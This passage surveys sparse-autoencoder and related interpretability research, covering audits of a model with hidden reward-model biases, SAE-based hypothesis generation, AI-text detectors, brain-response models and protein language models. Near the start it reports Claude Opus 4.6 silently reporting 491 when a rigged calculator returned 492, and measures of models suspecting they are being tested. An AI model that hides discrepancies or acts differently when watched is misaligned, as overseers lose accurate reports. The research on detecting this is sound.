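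The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it began as a copy of the audited model, which had learned about the Oxford study. Its verbalizer might therefore have described the study from what that model had learned rather than from the activation. However, descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which suggests that the descriptions do depend on the activation. A more direct check would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku and see whether its descriptions still mentioned the study.

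The scoring also favoured explicit statements. The researchers had changed an earlier scoring rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rule undervalued. An agent can satisfy the new rule more easily with a sentence that names the root cause than with a group of latents it has to connect for itself.

### Fluent but false descriptions

A well-written description can still be wrong, and nothing in the training rewards the verbalizer for accuracy. One NLA wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as naming a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and that training did not make them less frequent. The false claims were usually related to the text's real subject, which makes them harder to notice. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details,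 and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

A reader can check these claims against the original text, but can't do the same for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions changed when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and looked for descriptions that mentioned being evaluated. They found at least one such description in 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model never mentioned being evaluated in its own writing. Making the prompts more realistic generally reduced the share of responses with these descriptions or left it unchanged.

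This supports using NLAs to compare sets of tests, but it doesn't establish how strongly the model suspected a test in any single conversation. On a blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than it appeared explicitly in the model's output, apparently because the sampled tokens missed the relevant passage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491, but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph built from SAE latents supported this by showing that a latent for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the question.

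## Finding patterns in collections of text

The studies described so far used text to learn about a language model. Researchers can also use a model with an SAE to learn about a collection of texts. The SAE turns each document into a list of active latents, and researchers look for latents that are more common in some documents than in others. For this purpose, the latents only have to describe the texts well, even if the model doesn't use them and they can't steer it.

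Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend SAEs for tasks in which researchers don't know beforehand which concepts matter. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for such tasks. It takes texts with known outcomes, such as star ratings, and produces short statements about what predicts those outcomes.

### From headlines to hypotheses

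Movva and colleagues took one of their datasets from Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing headlines. The site randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. For each article, they paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates. The task was to find what distinguishes the headlines that got more clicks. They used 8,800 pairs to find hypotheses, 1,000 to choose settings and 4,400 to test the results, and made sure no headline appeared in both the training and test data.

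The method has five steps:

1. **Embed the texts.** An OpenAI embedding model turns each headline into one vector of 1,536 numbers.
2. **Train an SAE on the vectors.** For the headlines, the researchers trained two TopK SAEs, with 256 and 32 latents, and pooled their latents. The SAEs can be this small because they only have to describe one collection.
3. **Select latents.** A regression predicts the winner of each pair from the differences between the two headlines' latents. An L1 penalty pushes the regression's weights towards zero, and the researchers adjust it until exactly 20 latents remain.
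4. **Name them.** GPT-4o sees ten texts that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes what sets the first group apart. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best separates strong from weak activations in a sample of 200 texts.
5. **Test the names.** GPT-4o mini reads the test headlines and marks which of the 20 named properties each one has, without seeing the latents. A second regression then shows which properties still predict the outcome. Because there are 20 tests, each must reach a p-value below 0.0025 instead of the usual 0.05.

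One of the selected latents was strongly active on a headline about rescuing an injured dog, which ended "What They Found Was A Big Surprise". It was weakly active on one that described a choice of cable package as "An Elaborate Illusion". GPT-4o labelled the latent as a reference to being surprised, shocked or unprepared. In the test data, headlines with this property were about 16 percentage points more likely to win their pair, a significant difference. The property was a weak predictor on its own, with an AUROC of 0.56. All 20 hypotheses together reached 0.69.

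A latent that predicts clicks is useful here only if its name fits, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the naming step can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

S(name) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the property and without the latent)

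Precision is how often the latent is active when the named property is present, and recall is how often the property is present when the latent is active. Suppose both are 0.95, the property is present in 5 percent of texts, and the latent is active in 5 percent. Then δ is about 0.05, so a latent with an S of 0.16 has a name with an S of at least 0.11. If precision and recall are only 0.8, δ rises to 0.21, which is more than the latent's S, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The names in the study averaged 0.84 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The theorem explains why accurate names matter, but it doesn't guarantee much about a typical one.

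### Comparison with topic models and direct prompting

Movva and colleagues also used 220,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp, with their star ratings, and 142,000 excerpts from speeches in the US Congress between 2005 and 2007, labelled with the speaker's party. They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic is a topic model, which groups texts with similar embeddings. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its neurons. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses directly. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset.

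| Method | Significant: headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost for speeches | Time for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

HypotheSAEs is cheap because the SAE processes every text and the language model only names and checks 20 latents. NLParam and HypoGeniC use a language model to check their hypotheses on every training text. To limit costs, the researchers gave them at most 20,000 texts, far fewer than HypotheSAEs had for reviews and speeches. HypoGeniC also proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than the GPT-4o that named the latents, so a stronger model might narrow its gap with HypotheSAEs. On headlines, however, all the methods had the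 full training set, and HypotheSAEs still had its widest lead.

Some of the 45 significant hypotheses repeat the same idea. Six of the 15 about restaurant reviews concern rude staff or poor service in slightly different words. Three researchers rated the 30 about headlines and speeches, and by majority vote 23 were both helpful and interpretable, compared with seven for BERTopic, the next best method.

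Movva and colleagues also tested whether the SAE was necessary. They kept the rest of the method but replaced the latents with coordinates of the embedding, principal components, or 20 neurons trained to predict the outcome. The best alternative produced 30 significant hypotheses instead of 45, and its names fitted less well, with an average F1 of 0.64.

Some of the hypotheses added to earlier research. Economists had previously listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches, and counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. In a larger run, HypotheSAEs produced 33 significant hypotheses, and adding them raised the AUROC to 0.74. The hypotheses were also easier to understand than the phrases. For example, the economists' list links "oil companies" with Democrats but doesn't show what the speakers thought of the companies. The matching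 hypothesis is that the speaker criticizes oil companies.

Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a similar analysis of the human ratings used to train chatbots. It found that people often preferred toxic answers, which a developer would want to know before training on the ratings.

### Comparing datasets and models

The same approach works without an outcome to predict. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compares collections of text using an SAE that Goodfire trained on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers run each document through Llama and record each latent's highest activation on any token. This gives an "SAE embedding" with 65,536 entries, most of which already have a description. Llama only processes the texts, so they can come from people or from any other model.

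Two collections can be compared by calculating the share of documents in each that activate a given latent, then subtracting one share from the other. One study used this method to compare Grok-4's answers to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models. A language model summarized the latents with the largest differences as hypotheses, and a judge model checked these against the answers. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. For example, when a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket, Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had never mentioned a basket.

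Having a language model read the answers and propose differences cost two to eight times as much as using the SAE, and the differences it found were smaller on average. They also tended to be broad qualities, such as flawed reasoning, while those found with the SAE were narrower, such as asking a clarifying question.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for unintended patterns in the data used to train Tulu 3, an open chat model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts often occurred with a latent for "hope" in the answers. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct" in answers to mathematics problems. A language model searching the same data had missed the pattern.

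The researchers then wrote new prompts that varied one property at a time and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the sentence, especially when a problem had several parts and featured a character. It sometimes used the sentence in answers to programming questions too. The pattern came from a formatting instruction that Tulu's developers had given to the model that wrote the examples.

### Detecting AI-written text

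Latents that distinguish two kinds of text can also classify new texts. Schools and journals use software to detect AI-written text, but the most accurate detectors give no reasons that an accused student could challenge. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors that use only latents with reliable descriptions.

The researchers ran the text through Gemma 2 2B and used Gemma Scope SAEs to encode the model's activations at four layers. They scored each latent by automated interpretation, using a Gemini model and 50 documents, and kept only those whose predicted and actual activations had a rank correlation of at least 0.7. They then trained a logistic regression on 610,000 texts by people and a wide range of language models to give each remaining latent a weight for or against AI authorship.

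They built one version on ordinary Gemma and another on a copy of Gemma they fine-tuned as a detector. For both, they trained the SAEs further on texts from the detection task. The table compares the two versions' AUROC with that of standard detectors.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of text | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, no SAE | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Grammar and punctuation features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
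| Binoculars (ready-made) | 0.758 | 0.867 | 0.850 |
| ReMoDetect (ready-made) | 0.765 | 0.916 | 0.732 |
| SAE latents, fine-tuned Gemma | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| SAE latents, ordinary Gemma | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of text but did worse on the COLING test set, and the SAE version of it also did worse there. The version built on ordinary Gemma did much better on that set. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of human texts by mistake, it caught 89 percent of the AI texts, compared with 53 percent for the fine-tuned detector. Wrongly flagging 5 percent of human texts would still mean many false accusations at a large school.

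The main comparison doesn't include a linear probe on ordinary Gemma's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes usually match or beat SAE latents, so the accuracy may come from Gemma rather than the SAEs. The clearer benefit of the SAEs is that a user can see which latents contributed most to a verdict and read a description of each.

In a separate test on reviews of machine learning papers, one of the strongest signs that GPT-4o had written a review was a double colon after a bold heading. It appeared in 54,293 AI-written reviews and 11 human ones. Sentences starting with "I" and opinions introduced with "seems" pointed to a human author. Every detector trained on these reviews was almost perfect, even the one based on grammar and punctuation, which suggests that the AI reviews contained obvious clues. A user who sees that a verdict depends on double colons can remove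 the latent that detects them or disregard the verdict.

To test the explanations, Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite documents to remove one described property at a time. The average change in the detector's score correlated with the latent's stated importance at about 0.8 for the paper reviews, but only 0.41 to 0.62 for general texts. The explanations can also help people evade detection. A simple request to make a text sound more human changed at most 8.7 percent of verdicts, while three rounds of rewriting with a list of the active latents changed 60 to 100 percent.

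### What testing on new texts can catch

If a latent has the wrong name, HypotheSAEs produces the wrong hypothesis. Of several candidate names for one latent in restaurant reviews, the best described disputes over bills or refunds, which explained 10 percent of the variation in ratings. The worst described the restaurant's attempts to deal with a complaint, which explained almost none. Movva and colleagues test the name rather than the latent on held-out reviews, so the worst name would have failed. They would have missed a real pattern without reporting a false one. This safeguard depends on GPT-4o mini applying the names correctly.

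The AI-text detectors lack this protection because they use the latents themselves, so a verdict can be accurate even if its explanation is wrong. When Dugan and colleagues informally checked some descriptions, about half were at least slightly too broad. The description "stop" was too broad in the same way for a neuron that fired only on phrases such as "don't stop".

Held-out testing can't show that a property causes the outcome. One hypothesis that passed was that Republican speeches contain the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress at the time, and the majority party manages the schedule, so the phrase probably reflects which party was running the session. Testing on more speeches from the same Congress would confirm the correlation without revealing this explanation, but the correlation might reverse in speeches from a period of Democratic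 control.

The headline data have a similar problem despite the random assignment. Upworthy's experiments can show that one headline attracted more clicks than another, but the two may differ in many ways besides the mention of surprise. A direct test would use pairs that differ only in whether they mention surprise.

Researchers can reduce the problem by adjusting for other differences between texts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step of HypotheSAEs to account for background variables chosen by the researcher, so it can't adjust for variables the researcher didn't think of. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses the latents to represent such differences, and it misses any that the latents don't capture. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured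 Data* (2025) applies SAEs in economics and combines them with methods for testing large numbers of hypotheses. This guards against chance findings but not misleading correlations.

Testing also can't reveal patterns that the SAE missed. For headlines, a predictor using the whole embedding had an AUROC 0.08 higher than one using all the latents. Larger SAEs didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train them. The theory of atomic features suggests that rare properties are the most likely to be missing.

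The embedding can miss patterns too, because it may represent what a text is about better than how it is written. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about such loops, while SAE embeddings returned one that actually repeated itself. Running HypotheSAEs with a second embedding model could uncover some of the missed patterns.

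## Brain responses to language and protein models

In HypotheSAEs, language models both name the latents and check the names. Neuroscientists and biologists can compare latents with evidence that doesn't come from a language model, such as brain scans or databases of what each part of a protein does.

### Predicting brain activity from sentences

An encoding model predicts how the brain responds to a sentence. It first turns the sentence into a list of numbers, usually a language model's activations averaged over the sentence's tokens. A linear regression then combines these numbers to predict the activity of one voxel, a small block of tissue in a brain scan.

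Such a model can predict well without explaining anything. The regression gives weights to activation coordinates that have no clear individual meaning, so critics say that this work relates one black box, the language model, to another, the brain. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, address this complaint by using SAE latents in place of the coordinates. They also add surprisal, the average negative log probability that the language model gives to a sentence's tokens, as a measure of how hard the sentence is to process:

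predicted response = c + w₀ · surprisal + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the latents' average activations over the sentence, and regression fits the constant c and the weights. For each voxel, a first regression with an L1 penalty selects a few latents, 18 on average, and a second regression sets the weights. The researchers test the fitted model on sentences left out of the fitting and adjust each score for noise in the scans.

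The brain data came from an earlier study in which eight people listened to 200 varied sentences three times each in a high-resolution MRI scanner. Lepori and colleagues used only left-hemisphere voxels, and generally only those that responded consistently across the repetitions.

The latents came from two existing SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One was a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, and the other was a Matryoshka SAE with about 32,000 latents. The first 128 latents in the Matryoshka SAE are the most general, and four further sets add progressively finer detail.

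The Matryoshka latents predicted brain responses about as well as the dense activations, and the JumpReLU latents did somewhat worse. The SAE latents did better than several earlier sets of readable features, including one made from language models' answers to 29 yes-or-no questions about each sentence.

### Latents for different parts of the brain

The earlier study had found two main patterns: some voxels followed how hard a sentence was to process, and others followed how abstract or concrete its meaning was. Lepori and colleagues first checked whether their method would find the same division. Adding latents gave no significant improvement over surprisal alone for voxels that responded most to difficult sentences, but it helped considerably for those that followed abstract or concrete meaning.

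A latent for places and scenes predicted lower activity in 156 of the 160 abstract voxels, and one for emotions and relationships predicted higher activity in 144. These latents fit the earlier interpretation. Their consistency across eight brains is partly to be expected, because the researchers had picked the 160 voxels for following the same pattern over the same sentences, which made the regressions likely to select similar latents.

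The latents selected for any single voxel were less stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis on each half of the sentences, the two sets selected for an abstract voxel shared on average only 24 percent of their combined members. How often each latent was selected across all the abstract voxels was much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.87 between the halves.

Lepori and colleagues also studied five regions of the brain's language network, three in the frontal lobe and two in the temporal lobe. Surprisal alone did relatively well in the frontal regions, and in one of them, the middle frontal gyrus, adding latents did not significantly improve on it. Latents helped more in the temporal regions. Two other datasets, one of people reading sentences and one of people listening to stories, also showed the smallest gain in the middle frontal gyrus and the largest in the anterior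 temporal region.

Much the same latents predicted responses in all five brain regions. Latents chosen for one voxel predicted voxels in other regions almost as well as voxels in the same region (0.50 versus 0.51). The drop between people was larger, from 0.61 within one brain to 0.49 across brains.

Latent 44, one of the two latents chosen most often, fires on the first token of a sentence, which seems to have little to do with the brain. But the researchers averaged its activations over each sentence, so its value also depends on the number of tokens. If the latent has a value of 10 on the first token and zero elsewhere, its average is 1 for a sentence of ten tokens and 0.5 for one of twenty. Every sentence had the same number of words, so those with more tokens contained rarer words that the tokenizer had split into pieces. Averaging therefore makes the latent measure something about word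 difficulty, which its usual description would not have revealed.

### Voxels that respond to people

Some voxels responded reliably to sentences but followed neither of the two main patterns. Most of these remained hard to predict, but 32 of the 160 in the first sample shared a set of latents, including ones for relationships and emotions, people taking part in events, and pronouns.

Lepori and colleagues took ten latents typical of this group and searched another 1,490 unexplained voxels for any that these latents predicted well. In five of the eight participants, they found more than three such voxels where most of the latents also had the same positive or negative effect as in the original group. Of these 178 voxels, 80 percent lay in a part of the left temporoparietal junction that other studies had linked to reasoning about what people think, compared with 23 percent of the voxels that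 the latents predicted well but with different effects.

The search did not use voxel locations, so the locations are independent evidence that these latents relate to people. But the researchers did not test which voxels in these participants respond to reasoning about other minds, and the pattern did not appear clearly in three of the eight participants.

### General and specific latents

The first 128 Matryoshka latents, 0.4 percent of the total, predicted responses in the language regions better than all the others combined. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the brain's response to language corresponds to the most general information in the language model.

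The preference for general latents has other possible explanations. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it may be too coarse to show a response to anything specific. Specific latents also fire only on suitable sentences, and only 24 percent of those in the finest set fired on any of the 200 sentences. But each set had dozens of latents that fired on at least 50 sentences, so a lack of active latents doesn't fully explain the result. Each regression was also trained on only about 160 sentences. With so little data, a regression that chooses from thousands of latents is more likely to pick some by chance than one that chooses from 128. However, the story data showed the same preference, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

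The study partly addresses the black-box complaint. A researcher can now say that a voxel's response rises with a latent for emotions and falls with one for scenery, and can design new sentences to test this. But the researchers named the latents by hand from the texts that activate them most, and the regression shows only that a latent and a voxel vary together.

### Protein latents and known annotations

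A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. ESM-2, for example, is a transformer that learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, expanding each activation from 320 numbers to 10,240 latents.

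The researchers compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database that records protein features such as binding sites and functional regions. They used half of a sample of 50,000 proteins to match latents with concepts and the other half to check the matches. A match needed an F1 score above 0.5 in both halves.

Simon and Zou had to adapt the F1 score because a latent often marks only part of a region. Latent 7653 fires on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. In the test data it never fired outside these domains, but it covered only 1.1 percent of the annotated amino acids, so its ordinary F1 would be about 0.02. They counted a region as found if the latent fired anywhere inside it, which raised the score to 1. This is reasonable if the latent is treated as a detector of the whole region, but it means that a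 latent can count as a match when it responds to only one or two positions in a family of proteins.

The table gives the highest counts for any layer.

| | Neurons | SAE latents | SAE latents, shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total per layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Matching a concept | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Share matching | 14% | 25% | 0% |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

The SAE had 55 times as many matches as the neurons, but there were also 32 times as many latents as neurons, so the share of latents with a match was less than twice the share of neurons with one. The rise from 15 to 143 matched concepts is more informative because extra latents for the same concept don't increase it, although having more latents still makes it easier to find a match for each concept.

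For the last column, Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights before training the SAE, as Bricken and colleagues had done with their one-layer model. The SAE trained on the shuffled ESM-2 still had hundreds of latents for individual amino acids, but none for any Swiss-Prot concept. The Swiss-Prot annotations therefore distinguished what the model had learned from what was already in its input, which automated interpretation had failed to do in the one-layer model.

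This control doesn't test whether training the SAE made a difference, which Korznikov and colleagues questioned with their random baselines. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins, includes a test closer to theirs. A latent gets a label only if it predicts a concept in new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size. In one SAE, 13.7 percent of the latents got a label, compared with 1.1 percent of those in the untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled latents fire on a few amino acids in each member of a protein family, much like latent 7653.

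### Unmatched latents and missing labels

Across layers, fewer than 20 percent of the InterPLM latents had a Swiss-Prot label. Simon and Zou therefore used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe a random 1,200 latents, including unlabelled ones, using about 40 proteins for each. Claude then predicted each latent's highest activation in other proteins, and the median correlation with the actual values was 0.72. How well a latent matched Swiss-Prot was only weakly related to how well Claude could describe it. But Claude also saw database information about each protein, so it could predict activation well by recognising the right protein family without knowing what in the sequence activates the latent.

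An apparent error by a latent can also reveal a missing label in a protein database. Latent 939 fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot except one, B2GFH1. That protein's sequence around the active position looked like the labelled examples, and InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix motif in it. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automated this kind of search and identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a classification of protein structures.

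The match with InterPro is good evidence that the motif is present but unlabelled in Swiss-Prot, though it comes from a database rather than an experiment. Simon and Zou report no laboratory tests of labels suggested by latents. They also propose unannotated binding sites in some bacterial enzymes, which they say need further validation.

Laboratory data do support protein latents in other ways. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many variants of a protein and measure how well each works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that the more positions at which a mutation weakened a latent tied to a known function, the more function the protein lost. The SAEs had not been trained on these measurements. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found latents that correlate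 with the temperature at which small antibody fragments unfold. These latents highlighted amino acids already known to stabilise the fragments, as well as new candidates.

Laboratory success isn't always evidence about the latents. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, reports that between 36 and 88 percent of its compact designed proteins bound to their targets in experiments. It designed them with ESMFold2, a structure prediction model. Biohub used SAE latents to help organise an atlas of 6.8 billion protein sequences, and the binding experiments don't test the atlas's groupings. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026), the atlas grouped gene-editing enzymes from distant branches of life despite their dissimilar sequences.

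### What a match can establish

Swiss-Prot records facts about proteins, not the features ESM-2 uses, which may include patterns that biologists have never named. The records are also incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short motifs contained only about 350 in 2025. A latent with no match may therefore represent something new, something useful only to the model, or nothing coherent.

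A public standard lets other researchers test a label on new cases. Evo 2, a language model for DNA, has a latent that its developers associated with prophages, which are viruses embedded in bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this latent on its own set of genomes. The latent fired cleanly in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a supervised classifier trained on Evo 2. Supervised methods also did better in the tests on text.

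A match that replicates on new proteins and exceeds these controls is good evidence that the model's activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, Simon and Zou steered with latents that fire on every third amino acid in proteins like collagen, where glycine recurs at that interval. Amplifying one of these latents on a single glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Amplifying latents for glycine in general changed only the prediction at the same position. The equivalent test for brain data would be to scan people as they listen to sentences written to activate one latent while keeping other properties fixed.

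Even a latent that affects a model's output may reflect only which things tend to occur together. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. About 52 percent of the Geneformer latents and 31 percent of the scGPT latents matched entries in biological databases. Setting a well-annotated Geneformer latent to zero typically changed the model's output more than twice as much for the genes in its annotation as for other genes.

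Kendiukhov then used data from experiments that suppressed individual genes, including 48 that code for transcription factors, which are proteins that control the activity of other genes. If the model had learned which genes a factor controls, suppressing that factor should specifically change latents linked to its known targets. This happened for only 3 of the 48. Training on cells from several tissues raised the number to 5, and Kendiukhov concludes that the model is the limitation, not the SAE. This makes narrow training data a less likely cause, but the SAE could still have missed the information for other reasons, such as feature absorption.
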